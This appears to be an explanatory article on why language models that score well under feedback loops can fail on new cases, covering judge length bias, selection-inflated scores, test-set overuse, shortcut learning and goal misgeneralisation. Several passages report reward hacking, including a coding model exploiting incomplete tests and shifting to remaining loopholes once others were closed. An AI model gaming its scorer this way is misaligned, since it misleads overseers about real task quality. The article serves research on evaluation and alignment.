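# Why language models that score well under feedback can fail to predict new cases

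## What is the difference between adapting to feedback and predicting new cases?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. After training a model on raw text, developers usually refine it by collecting its answers, attaching a score or comment to each one, and changing the model or its instructions so that later answers score better. This cycle is a feedback loop, and whatever supplies the feedback is the scorer. A scorer can be a person, a reward model (a network that learns from human preferences to assign a number to an answer), a judge model (a second language model instructed to grade answers), or an ordinary program, such as a set of tests that runs the code a model has written.

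The score stands in for a property the developers care about, such as whether an answer is correct or whether a particular person would like it. This property is the target criterion. Adaptation is improvement in the score on the cases in the feedback loop, as measured by the loop's scorer. Transfer is accuracy or quality, as measured by the target criterion, on cases that played no part in the loop. Adaptation can bring transfer, but it can also happen without it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) attributes this to compression. A scorer reduces a complex human value to a simple number, so many different behaviours get the same number, and optimisation pushes the model towards behaviours whose score stays high while their real value drops. Researchers call this reward hacking.

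### An example: explanations and their length

A model might write short explanations of everyday science, such as why the Moon has phases or how a vaccine works. A judge model scores each explanation, and the developers revise the writing model to raise that score. They want readers to understand the subject afterwards, so understanding is the target criterion. Direct observability is whether the scorer when scoring, or the model when judging, can see the target criterion itself. Here the judge can't, because it has only the text and has to infer readers' understanding from that.

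A model might infer clarity from length. Longer explanations may well be clearer on average, since they have room to define terms and give an example. Length would then be a proxy cue, a feature that accompanies the target criterion in the cases seen but is not the criterion and may not accompany it in other cases. A short, clear explanation paired with a long, padded one is a cue-conflict item, because judging by the cue and judging by the criterion lead to different answers.

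Some evidence suggests that length is a realistic choice. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) compared human and model ratings of explanations for automated recommendations. Longer explanations tended to get higher ratings from both, with a rank correlation of 0.458 for people and 0.506 for models (0 means no relation, 1 means identical order). Nobody measured what the raters had understood, so the longer explanations may have been better. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) describes an experiment closer to the example. One language model rewrites essays over several rounds while another grades them against a rubric and suggests improvements. Human annotators rate the essays independently, and their ratings are needed to tell whether an essay improved or only scored higher.

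### Writing a good explanation and recognising one

Producing an item that scores high is a different task from correctly judging an item that someone else supplies. Language models can succeed at either task while failing at the other.

In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to tell valid from invalid Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. The model ranked the valid route above the invalid one 99.3% of the time on networks that were not in its training data. When it had to write a route itself, it never produced a valid one, even for the training networks.

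Their proof shows how this can happen. The reward in this setup is β ln(π/π₀), where π is the probability that the trained model gives a response, π₀ is the probability before training, and β is a constant. To separate right answers from wrong ones by a margin δ, the total probability of right answers does not need to grow by more than a factor of exp(δ/β). If that factor is ten, a right answer that started with a probability of one in a trillion ends at ten in a trillion. That is enough to rank it correctly, but still far too low for the answer to appear in practice.

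Models show a similar lag when they learn facts, and also its reverse. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught invented facts to four families of open models, at two sizes each, and found that the models could confirm a fact before they could state it. When the researchers then rewrote the training sentences to change the answer, the models switched to stating the new answer, but when asked whether the old one was correct, they still accepted it along with the new one. The training text never said that the old answer had become false, so nothing had taught the models to reject it.

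A model tuned to write responses people like can still be poor at predicting which of two existing responses they prefer. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) tested how often such models gave the preferred response the higher probability. On common preference datasets, most did so less than 60% of the time. Early in training, this ranking accuracy rose together with the win rate, which is how often raters prefer a model's responses to a rival's, but once the model had moved far from its starting point, the two went in opposite directions. Probability is an imperfect measure of judgement, because a longer text gets a lower probability just by having more words. Correcting for length raised four models' accuracy from 40–42% to 53–54% on one dataset, still not much better than chance. *UQ* (2025), which built a test from questions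 without known answers, also found that across model families, a model that is better at answering questions is not necessarily better at checking answers.

A model's judgments can be consistent but wrong, which is easy to miss. Choice consistency is the degree to which a chooser decides the same way across repetitions, rewordings and related choices. A model that always picks the longer explanation is perfectly consistent, but it gets every cue-conflict item wrong.

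### Four measurements

S(x, y) is the score that the judge gives explanation y of topic x, and T(x, y) is how well readers understand the topic after reading the explanation. An unseen item is a case that supplied no feedback and played no part in selecting the model, the prompt or the output.

| | Inside the loop, on what the model writes | On unseen items that someone else supplies |
|---|---|---|
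| Scorer | Average S, which the loop reports about itself while it is optimising (the within-loop score) | How often the model correctly predicts which explanation gets the higher S |
| Target | Average T, which needs real readers | How often the model correctly predicts which explanation has the higher T |

The developers get the within-loop score for free. Everything else in the table takes extra work, and it is tempting to let the free number stand in for the rest. (Transfer also covers the quality of what the model itself writes on new topics, which belongs beside the bottom right cell.)

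Any of the four can be high while another is low. If the model pads its explanations, average S rises while readers get lost and average T falls. If the judge happens to be good, the model may pick up a template that suits the topics in the loop. Average T is then high, but the model can't predict which of two explanations by strangers readers would follow. A model that has picked up the judge's preference for length will predict S very well on new pairs and T badly wherever S and T conflict. A model can also predict correctly that padding will confuse readers and pad anyway, because padding raised the score. If the developers just sample many explanations and keep the top scorer, the within-loop score rises although the model has learned nothing about the judge.

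Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, measured nearly everything in this table for programming. They trained a model on an incomplete set of tests, while the real target was to pass the complete set. The pass rate on the incomplete tests rose to 0.86, while the pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 0.49 near training step 100 and then fell to 0.12.

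At each stage they also showed the model a fixed set of finished programs and asked whether each one solved its task and whether it would pass the tests. Among programs that passed the incomplete tests but failed the complete ones, the share that the model defended as correct in its reasoning fell from 82% at step 40 to 14% at step 200, while the share it acknowledged as wrong rose from 11% to 74%. The model got better at recognizing faulty programs even as the programs it wrote got worse. Because these percentages cover only faulty programs, a general drift towards calling programs wrong would also produce this shift, but the results are hard to explain if the model had simply lost track of correctness.

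Predicting the scorer can even be a goal in its own right. To use computing power more efficiently, *RPRA* (2026) has models forecast the score an external judge will give a response before they write it. A model could become excellent at forecasting these scores even if the judge were terrible at assessing responses.

A difference between S and T does harm when it favours some outputs over others, as a bonus for length does. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a harmless difference, in which a scorer adds the same undeserved bonus to every output. The scores are wrong, but the ranking is still correct, so choosing the output with the highest S also gives the highest T.

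### Where the improvement sits

Wahi distinguishes three places that can hold an adaptation. The first is the weights, the numbers inside the model that determine its output. Training changes them, and the model then writes longer explanations wherever it runs. The second is the selection step, which doesn't change the weights. The system samples several explanations and returns the one with the highest score (best-of-n), so the bias towards length is in the scorer and the selection. The third is the standing instructions, examples or memory that the model receives with each task. Developers, or another model working for them, rewrite this text and add a line such as "explain in full detail".

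Anyone can read a line of text, but reading it is a poor guide to its effect across thousands of topics. Wahi cites an example from an earlier paper by the same author, *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026). A revised prompt raised the share of rationales that a judge accepted from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary. The system's precision at identifying defects, its actual task, did not change.

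Where the adaptation happens matters for testing. Without its judge, the model in a best-of-n system writes and judges exactly as it did before, so testing the model alone can't detect what the loop achieved. Real systems also combine prompting, selection and training. For example, a prompt makes long explanations common, selection keeps the longest, and the developers then train the model on those explanations, which moves the tendency into the weights.

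### What moves and what stays fixed

Wahi makes a separate distinction between three processes, and it turns on which parts of the loop change.

In selection-induced concentration, the generator (the model that writes the candidates) and the scorer both stay fixed. Users receive more of what scores high, but the model could already have written all of it. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) shows that when a judge picks from two responses, the gain in quality equals the variation in quality between responses multiplied by the judge's skill, above chance, at ranking them. If the model always writes equally good explanations, or the judge ranks at random, the gain is zero. The winner's score can still rise, because choosing the highest of several noisy scores inflates it (the selection effect).

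In fixed-evaluator adaptation, developers repeatedly revise a model's weights or prompt against an unchanged scorer. The scorer keeps the same errors, such as overrating long answers, so each round of revision can exploit them further.

In evaluator-policy co-adaptation, the scorer changes along with the model (the "policy"). Someone notices the padding and instructs the judge to penalise it, and in the next rounds of training the model learns another cue that raises its score, perhaps tidy headings. Scores from before and after the change to the judge are not comparable. To reproduce one round of this process, Beigi and colleagues took a model that already exploited three known loopholes in the tests, closed two by hand, and continued training. In each version of the experiment, the exploitation moved to the remaining loophole, which then accounted for 85–91% of it.

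### New cases from the same source and new cases of another kind

A test item can be kept out of training and still not count as unseen. If developers check a set of held-out test explanations every week to decide which version of the model to keep, that set has become part of the feedback loop. This is why *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* recommends keeping a portion of the data hidden from anything that proposes changes.

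Some unseen items come from the same source as the loop's cases, with new science topics but the same sort of writers and the same mix of long and short texts. If the model fails on these, it has probably memorised particular topics or had a lot of luck inside the loop. Other unseen items are of a different kind, such as explanations for children, translations, or pairs in which the shorter text is always the clearer one. A model that passes on the first group but fails on the second has learned something general that may depend on a regularity the new items break. A model that judges clarity by length would show this pattern, but so would one that lacks knowledge about children. Distinguishing these two explanations requires items that change only the link between length and clarity.

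How well a learner must cope with change depends partly on how learning is defined. de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, uses a demanding definition from learning theory, under which a system has learned a task only if, with high probability, its error stays below a bound on new inputs from any distribution over the same kind of input. de Wynter tested whether four models could learn nine formal tasks, such as checking a property of a string of symbols, from examples in the prompt. Accuracy fell as the test items became less like the examples, especially when the prompt made the model reason in steps or when an automatic optimiser had rewritten it. The models date from 2023 and 2024 and none had built-in reasoning, so the size of the effect may differ in current systems.

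New cases can differ from the training data in more than one way. Razin and colleagues compared two ways of computing a reward from the same language model, one using the probability it gives a response and the other using an extra output layer on top of its internal representation. The probability-based method did worse than the other when responses were paraphrased or translated, but as well or better when the subject switched to mathematics or code. A test of only one kind of change could therefore have favoured either method.

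Wahi distinguishes testing with a new scorer from testing on new inputs. If a judge favours long answers, testing on new topics with the same judge will reveal whether a model memorised the old topics, but not whether it pads its answers. A second judge might detect the padding, unless it also favours long answers.

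## How can a score rise when nothing about the scoring rule has been learned?

A simple program can raise the score of an explanation of the Moon's phases without containing any information about what makes an explanation good. It deletes or swaps a sentence at random, sends the result to the judge, and keeps the change if the score goes up. After a few hundred rounds the score may be much higher, but the program stores only the current text and its score, so it has no way to predict which of two new explanations would score higher.

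A score can rise when nothing about the scoring rule has been learned because finding one good item only requires comparing the items tried. Suppose a developer wants an explanation that the judge would place in the top 1% of everything a model writes. A random explanation misses the top 1% with probability 0.99, so 300 of them all miss it with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Keeping the one the judge rates highest of 300 therefore succeeds about 95% of the time, whether the judge rewards clarity, length or frequent use of the letter e. Predicting the judge's verdict on any pair of explanations is much harder, because it requires knowing the rule across the whole range of explanations.

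Search can still produce evidence about the rule. Suppose explanations differ in ten yes-or-no features, such as whether they have a heading or an example, which makes 1,024 combinations. A program that starts from one combination and flips each feature once, keeping the flips that help, tries only 11 of them. If each feature adds a fixed amount to the score and there is no noise, those 11 scores determine the scores of all 1,024 combinations. But working out the other scores requires keeping those 11 and doing the calculation, and a program that stores only the best combination discards them. If features interact (say headings help long texts and hurt short ones), even all 11 scores don't determine most of the rule.

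### Searching near the current best

Many loops make each new candidate by changing the best one so far. This can be an efficient way to improve a score, but it gathers little evidence about how the judge scores other kinds of text. Suppose the judge's score rises by a fixed amount per word, plus random noise with standard deviation σ. After n trials, the standard error of the estimated amount per word is σ/(s√n), where s is the standard deviation of the lengths tried. If a loop tries texts averaging 400 words with a standard deviation of 10, its standard error is 15 times as large as that of a loop with a standard deviation of 150, and it needs 225 times as many trials to reach the same precision. The problem is worse near a peak, where small changes barely affect the score and noise hides their effect. Trials around 400 words also can't show how the judge treats a text of 80 words, however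 many are run.

*Prior Knowledge or Search?* (Redko, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) measured how language models search when they know almost nothing about the problem. The researchers gave three models 50 attempts to find the lowest value of an unknown function, showing them only the search boundaries and their own earlier proposals with the results. For comparison, the researchers ran CMA-ES, a standard algorithm that keeps a bell-shaped distribution over promising points and reshapes it as results come in.

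On 100 invented functions with many local minima, the model gpt-oss-120b beat CMA-ES 78 times, although its proposals covered only 10.9% of the search area and those of CMA-ES covered 44.8%. These functions have so many low points that searching downhill from almost anywhere was good enough. On 100 problems based on physical systems, where good solutions are isolated, the same model won only 37 times. On 48 five-dimensional problems, it won 11 times. The other two models also did well on the invented functions and badly on the five-dimensional problems, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro did not search narrowly, covering 70.9% of the area on the invented functions.

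Redko and colleagues also showed the models ten random points with their values and asked for more proposals. The next proposal was always closer to the best point than to the latest one. Telling the models to act as Bayesian optimisers, which deliberately test regions they are unsure about, did not change this. The researchers recorded where the models searched and how well they did, but did not ask them to predict values at untried points. The results show that a search can succeed while leaving nine-tenths of the range unexplored.

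### How choosing a winner inflates its score

In these examples the winner really does score higher than its rivals. A score can also rise when every candidate is equally good.

Suppose a developer writes 100 prompts, and a model's true accuracy is 60% with each of them. The developer tests each prompt on 50 questions. The standard error of a measured accuracy is √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the true accuracy and n is the number of questions. Here it is √(0.6 × 0.4/50) = 0.069, or 6.9 percentage points. Some prompts will score about 53% and others about 67% by luck, and the developer picks the one with the highest score.

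We can estimate the winner's expected score by treating the errors in the scores as independent draws from a normal distribution. Let Φ(z) be the probability that one standard normal draw falls below z. Then k draws all fall below z with probability Φ(z)ᵏ. Differentiating gives the density of the largest draw, kφ(z)Φ(z)ᵏ⁻¹, where φ is the normal density. The average of z under this density is the expected maximum, which is about 2.5 for 100 draws. With a standard deviation of 6.9 percentage points, the winner's expected score is 60 + 2.5 × 6.9, or about 77%. (An exact calculation, which counts correct answers in whole numbers, gives 76.8%.) On 50 new questions the winner's expected score is 60%, because its luck on the old questions does not carry over.

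| Prompts tried | Winner's expected score, 50 questions each | Winner's expected score, 500 questions each | Winner's true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 60.0% | 60% |
| 10 | 70.7% | 63.4% | 60% |
| 100 | 77.4% | 65.5% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 82.5% | 67.1% | 60% |

The inflation grows slowly with the number of prompts tried and is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions. A developer who keeps trying prompts will therefore see the best score rise slowly for a long time, in a curve that looks a lot like learning.

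The calculation assumes that all the prompts are equally good, that their errors are independent, and that the new questions come from the same source as the old ones. Independence is the least realistic assumption, because developers usually test every prompt on the same 50 questions. If those happen to be easy, every score goes up, but this shared luck doesn't affect which prompt wins. If each pair of errors has correlation ρ, the expected inflation is multiplied by √(1−ρ). With ρ = 0.5 the winner's expected score is about 72%, and with ρ = 0.8 it is about 68%. If the errors are perfectly correlated, selection causes no inflation, although an easy set of questions can still make every prompt look better than it is.

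Testing the winner on new questions removes only the luck that came with the old ones. A judge's bias towards long answers still affects the winner's score if the same judge does the marking.

### How much of an observed gain is real

Usually some prompts really are better than others, so a winner's lead is part skill and part luck. If score = true value + independent noise, the covariance between the score and the true value is var(true), and the variance of the score is var(true) + var(noise). The slope of the line that best predicts true values from scores is the ratio of the two:

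expected true gain = observed gain × var(true) / (var(true) + var(noise))

Both gains are relative to the average of all candidates. For normal variables, this line is the exact conditional expectation for the winner as well as for any other candidate, so picking the highest requires no further correction.

Suppose the 100 prompts have true accuracies that average 60% with a standard deviation of 3 points. The true variance is 9 and the noise variance on 50 questions is about 48, so only 9/57, or 16%, of an observed gain is real on average. The winner will score about 79%, but its expected true accuracy is 63%. With 500 questions per prompt, the noise variance falls to 4.8 and the real share rises to 65%. The winner's expected score falls to 69%, but its expected true accuracy rises to 66%.

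The formula can be badly wrong when the true values are far from normally distributed. If 99 prompts have a true accuracy of 60% and one has 85%, a score of 86% almost certainly belongs to the 85% prompt, but under the formula most of its lead would count as luck.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, tested how misleading winners' scores are in practice. They used two automatic prompt tuners, eleven open models, and mathematics and law questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. The tuners used one set of questions to produce shortlists of prompts, which the researchers then scored on another set. The top score averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above a reference value, depending on the subject and the tuner. Their own method, SIREN, repeatedly splits the questions in two, uses one half to weight the prompts, and measures accuracy on the other half. Its average error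 was at most 0.2 points.

Most of that gap is not due to luck. The reference value is the accuracy of a rule that picks a prompt from the shortlist at random, favoring those with higher scores. With the experiment's settings, a prompt that scores ten points above another is only about 1.1 times as likely to be picked, so the reference is close to the shortlist's average. The top prompt beats the reference partly because it is a better prompt. Zhang and colleagues compared each method's result with the accuracy it was supposed to estimate on fresh data. The winner's score was off by 0.22 points on average, and SIREN's by 0.24.

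The selection effect was small when researchers picked once from a finished shortlist. In their simulations, it grew with the number of candidates, as the derivation predicts. The main experiment also kept the scoring questions away from the tuner, but many real loops do not.

### Using one test set many times

Every test score gives a little information about the hidden answers, and a program that uses many scores can accumulate this information without learning anything about the subject. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions with answers set by coin flips, so no method can predict them. A program submits 501 sets of random answers. Whenever a set scores below 50%, the program reverses all its answers, which raises the score above 50%. The sets now match the hidden answers about 51.3% of the time on average. The program then answers each question by majority vote among the 501 sets.

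The vote adds up all these small advantages and scores about 71%. Submitting only the best of the 501 random sets would have given about 55%. On new coin flips, both get 50%, because what the program learned applies only to these 1,000 answers.

Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt described an attack of this kind on competition leaderboards in *The Ladder* (2015). They proposed publishing a new score only when it beats the previous best by a set margin, which reduces how much competitors can learn from each submission. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, appeared the same year and studied the general problem of analysts who choose each question after seeing earlier answers from the same data.

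If someone fixes k questions in advance and answers them all from n data points, the largest error grows roughly like √(log(k)/n), so even thousands of questions do limited harm. If later questions can depend on earlier answers, the error can grow much faster, like √(k/n). Dwork and colleagues proved that adding a little random noise to each answer allows many more adaptive questions before the answers become unreliable. The noise hides the small differences that the coin-flip attack adds up.

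A developer who keeps revising a prompt against the same test is also asking adaptive questions. This usually leaks information less efficiently than the majority vote, but the worst-case results don't show how much less. Keeping the test data hidden until the work is finished avoids the problem.

### Whether language models use feedback when they search

A language model can also do well in a loop because of what it learned before the loop began. If it proposes 100 genes per round for a laboratory to test, successes will accumulate even if the results don't affect its choices. Researchers test whether the results matter by running the same loop with the results missing or shuffled. In the following gene experiments, they looked up the outcomes in existing datasets and kept the models' weights fixed, so feedback could affect the models only through the prompt.

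Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, found that shuffling the feedback had no effect on how well an existing agent chose genes to switch off. The agent chose 128 genes in each of five rounds, and the researchers counted hits, meaning genes whose loss produces the cellular response under study. In one version, they randomly reassigned the results among the genes. Averaged over five datasets, the agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet found 53.1 hits with real results and 54.1 with shuffled ones.

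The results contained usable information, at least in some datasets. On one, a standard statistical method using Llama 3.1's internal representations of the genes found 147.8 hits, while the agent running on Llama found 39.4. But the statistical methods were less reliable than this comparison suggests. On another dataset, the same method found 23 hits and the agent found 44.

*Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?* (Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion with a newer model and more runs. The data came from Cell Painting, a technique that stains parts of cells and measures their appearance under a microscope. For each of ten measurements, such as the brightness of the nucleus, the agent looked for genes whose removal changes that measurement. It could test 1,000 of about 8,000 genes, in ten rounds of 100. The researchers ran each condition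 ten times per measurement, for 800 runs in all.

Random choice found 11.0 hits on average. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 20.4 without feedback, 18.4 with shuffled feedback and 29.3 with real feedback. A version that also received more detail about each gene's effects and kept a running list of hypotheses found 31.4. Real feedback helped on all ten measurements, and its advantage grew over the rounds. Prior knowledge alone does not easily explain this.

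The measured benefit of real feedback depends on the baseline. Shuffled feedback lowers a model's performance if the model relies on it, and on the three hardest measurements it cut discoveries by 30–40% compared with no feedback. The gain of 8.9 hits over no feedback is therefore a better estimate of what real feedback adds than the gain of 10.9 over shuffled feedback.

The model used the feedback in a fairly simple way. When one member of a protein complex was a hit, it tested the other members. Feedback raised the number of hits from 17.0 to 43.1 on a measurement where related genes had similar effects, but only from 12.8 to 14.3 on another. The software also helped by counting which name prefixes were most common among the hits and putting the top five in the prompt. Genes in the same family often share a prefix, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the pattern the model would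 have found by itself. Nobody asked the model to classify arbitrary untested genes, so the hit counts show that feedback improved the search, but not how much of the underlying rule the model had learned.

Model ability seems to explain some of the disagreement with Gupta and colleagues. With the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, feedback raised the average only from 20.1 to 21.8, which was not statistically significant. In the feedback runs, about 45% of the genes it proposed were not in the library (compared with 9% for Sonnet 4.6), and the software filled many of the empty places at random. The newer model differs in other ways too, and Wainrib and colleagues do not credit the whole improvement to its lower error rate. They also warn that real laboratories would supply noisier results than their dataset.

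Results for newer models tested on more varied data fall between these two findings. In *Biology-in-the-loop*, Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues (2026) ran several models on 20 gene-switching experiments and either showed or withheld the results of earlier rounds. Withholding results avoids misleading the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 4.71 times as many hits as random choice would with the results, and 4.38 times as many without them. For GLM-5.1, the figures were 4.00 and 3.65. All the models tested this way did better with the results, so they did use them, but Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.1 kept about 90% of their advantage over random choice without them.

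Learning to use feedback may require separate training. Edwards and colleagues trained a small network on 1,349 earlier experiments and rewarded it for finding hits that it would have missed without seeing the results so far. It started more slowly than Gemini but kept improving as results came in, and reached 4.83. The best combination, in which a language model chose genes for three rounds before the network took over, reached 5.67.

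Feedback can make a model's output worse when the task is unfamiliar. Redko and colleagues asked models to write and revise kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors, over five rounds. They compared CUDA, a widely used language, with TVM IR, a much rarer one. On the more difficult set with small inputs, the share of gpt-oss-120b's programs that ran correctly rose from 33% to 44% in CUDA but fell from 65% to 35% in TVM IR, even though the model had started from a working program in TVM IR. The two tasks differed in more than the language, so unfamiliarity may not be the only cause.

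*Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?* (Zeng and Luo, 2026) measured prediction directly. Zeng and Luo had a language model try to improve a separate program that predicts protein measurements. They replayed 36 existing sets of measurements, starting with 96 results and adding 96 in each of six rounds, and tested the program on data that the feedback loop never used. Letting the language model control both the edits and the choice of what to measure next did no better than random edits. The difference in rank correlation, on a transformed scale, was −0.008 (95% confidence interval −0.034 to 0.018). This interval is too wide to show that the two approaches are equally good.

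In a more limited role, with the program picking its measurements at random, the model's edits improved the rank correlation by 0.043 on the same scale compared with no edits. But under full control, six rounds of feedback and revision did not detectably improve on a single recommendation made at the start.

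## How do proxy cues come to replace the target criterion?

A model can also learn the wrong rule from feedback. Feedback separates two rules only on cases where they give different answers. If they agree on every scored case, they earn the same score, and more training on those cases can't favour either. By Bayes' rule, the odds of rule A over rule B after scoring equal the odds beforehand multiplied by P(scores | A)/P(scores | B). When the rules agree on every scored case, that ratio is 1 and the odds don't change, so which rule the model learns still depends on whatever made one more likely before the feedback.

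*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a small example with Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model. The prompt contained ten dialogues in which a computer evaluates an expression such as j + o − 6 by asking the user for the unknown values. Every expression had exactly two unknowns. One rule that fits all ten dialogues is to ask for each unknown value and then answer. Another is to do the same but always ask at least one question. Gopher responded correctly to expressions with one or three unknowns, but when given 6 + 2, which has none, it asked "What's 6?"

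### Telling two rules apart

A proxy cue and the target criterion usually disagree on at least a few cases. Suppose a feedback loop contains 100 pairs of explanations, and in 90 of them readers understand the longer explanation better. In the other 10, the cue-conflict items, they understand the shorter one better. Outside the loop, length and understanding agree on only 55 of 100 pairs, perhaps because editors have trimmed the texts.

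A model that always picks the longer text scores 90% inside the loop and 55% outside. Another model judges understanding itself but makes random mistakes on 10% of pairs, so it scores 90% in both places. Out of 100 pairs inside the loop, length and understanding favor the same text in 90 and different texts in 10. The length-follower gets all 90 agreeing pairs right and all 10 conflicting pairs wrong, while the other model gets about 81 of the agreeing pairs and 9 of the conflicting pairs right. The two rules give different answers only on the conflicting pairs. On the rest, the length-follower scores higher because it makes no random mistakes.

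| How the model chooses | Accuracy inside the loop | Accuracy outside | Conflict pairs where it picks the longer text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the longer text | 90% | 55% | 100% |
| Judges understanding, with 10% random error | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| Follows length on a random half of pairs, judges understanding perfectly on the rest | 95% | 77.5% | 50% |
| Guesses | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The mixed strategy is the most accurate inside the feedback loop, so a developer who selects models by their accuracy there would choose it over the one that does better outside it.

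Small tests can miss the problem. If 10% of a large pool are conflict pairs, a random sample of 20 pairs contains none with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. A developer needs 29 pairs for a 95% chance of including at least one, and 299 if only 1% of the pool are conflict pairs. Even then, the developer has to examine the conflict pairs separately, because the first two models in the table have the same expected total score.

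*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes tests built on this idea. In the training data, a shortcut always gives the right answer. In the test data, the researchers break that link but leave the intended calculation valid. Accuracy on data like the training set shows whether the model can learn the task. To find out which rule it learned, the researchers look at both accuracy on the altered data and the shortcut rate, which is the share of answers that match the shortcut. For example, accuracy alone would barely separate the length-follower, at 55%, from a guesser, at 50%, but the length-follower picks the longer text every time and the guesser only half the time.

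### Where the idea comes from

Much of the early evidence came from image recognition. Networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, classify objects mainly by texture, while people go by shape. Such a network might mistake a hairless cat for an elephant because of the cat's wrinkly skin. Other networks rely on the background of a photograph rather than the object. Researchers call this shortcut learning, a term associated with a 2020 paper by Robert Geirhos and colleagues. A shortcut works on the training data and on new data from the same source, so an ordinary held-out test doesn't expose it.

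*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) attributes the problem to underspecified training procedures, which can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. Developers often treat these predictors as equivalent, although they can behave very differently in use. Shah and colleagues point out that even chance, such as a network's random starting values, can determine which predictor the procedure returns. A retrained model may therefore get the same held-out score but follow a different rule.

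Goal misgeneralisation is the corresponding idea for systems that act. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the only reward comes from collecting a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. The reward was correct throughout training, but the agent had earned the same amount whether it was pursuing the coin or the end of the level.

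Success on new levels can hide an agent's reliance on a proxy cue. In the follow-up *CoinRun* (2023), a similar agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels where the coin's position was random, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The researchers thought the trained agent's small lead could come from avoiding monsters and lava, since it did not seek out the coin and would run past it.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) distinguishes goal misgeneralisation from goal misspecification, in which the training objective fails to capture what people want. If a judge gives extra points for length, the objective is misspecified. Even if the judge scores understanding perfectly, the goal has misgeneralised if the model learns to pad its explanations because long ones happened to be clearer in training. Both problems can occur in the same training loop.

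### What favours the cue

A proxy cue can replace the target criterion even when the cue is less reliable. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguished a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the right answer) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). They generated data with two hidden features, a core feature that indicated the right answer 90% of the time and a shortcut that was no more reliable, and usually less. They made the shortcut more available by multiplying its signal in the input.

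When both features were 90% reliable, the networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was less reliable than the core feature. Because the features were correlated, an ideal classifier would also use the shortcut somewhat, so Hermann and colleagues counted only reliance beyond that as bias. The bias grew as they added layers to the network. Linear models showed little of it. The researchers also proved that, among simplified two-layer networks, linear ones have no availability bias while a common nonlinear type does.

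The same thing happened with pictures. The researchers drew a large circle and a smaller square, and the colour of each gave a clue to the answer. A standard image network, ResNet-18, relied too heavily on the circle even when the square was the better guide. None of these experiments used language models, so they don't show how strong the effect is in a loop that refines text. But length seems highly available. Every added sentence changes it, while judging whether readers will understand an explanation requires following it and knowing what they already know.

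The features a network can extract before training can also affect which cue it learns to use. Hermann and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks, given two equally predictive features, usually came to represent the one that was easier to extract from them before training. A language model has already trained on an enormous amount of text before it receives feedback, so it may already associate length or confident phrasing with quality. Strengthening that association could take less change than learning a new one.

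A close match with the correct answer in the training data also helps a cue replace the target criterion. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) varied how closely a shortcut matched the true answer and found that a closer match made the shortcut more available. When several shortcuts affected the same task, however, the paper's availability measure couldn't detect one that the network learned later than another. A developer who finds and removes a model's preference for long answers could likewise overlook its preference for headings.

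A model can follow a proxy cue even when its feedback contains evidence against it. Shah and colleagues trained an agent in a game where apples add a point, monsters take one away on contact, and shields protect against monsters. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were present almost throughout, so collecting shields was usually sensible. The agent sometimes got points for eating apples but never for collecting a shield. This was enough to show that shields mattered only as protection, but always favouring shields did nearly as well as valuing them only for that purpose.

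In 200-step episodes, the agent kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, and collected fewer apples than an agent trained on long episodes. Training on 100-step episodes, which included periods without monsters, removed almost all of the difference. The 90-to-10 example has the same weakness, because getting every conflict pair right would add only ten points to the length-follower's score.

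The scorer's own errors can reverse that small incentive. Suppose the judge is right on every pair where length and understanding agree, but picks the longer text in 70% of conflict pairs. The loop then rewards agreement with the judge:

| Rule the model follows | Agreement with the judge, inside the loop | Agreement with readers, inside | Agreement with readers, outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the judge exactly | 100% | 93% | 68.5% |
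| Always picks the longer text | 97% | 90% | 55% |
| Judges understanding perfectly | 93% | 100% | 100% |

A perfect judge of understanding scores lowest on the measure that drives training. More data from the judge providing the feedback would only make that ranking more certain. If that judge picked the longer text in fewer than half of the pairs where length and understanding conflict, judging by understanding would score higher than judging by length, but an exact copy of the judge would still score highest.

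### How optimisation breaks the link

In these examples, someone other than the model supplies the new cases. When a model writes the explanations itself, those explanations are the new cases, and training changes them. This can push the cue into a range where it no longer accompanies the target.

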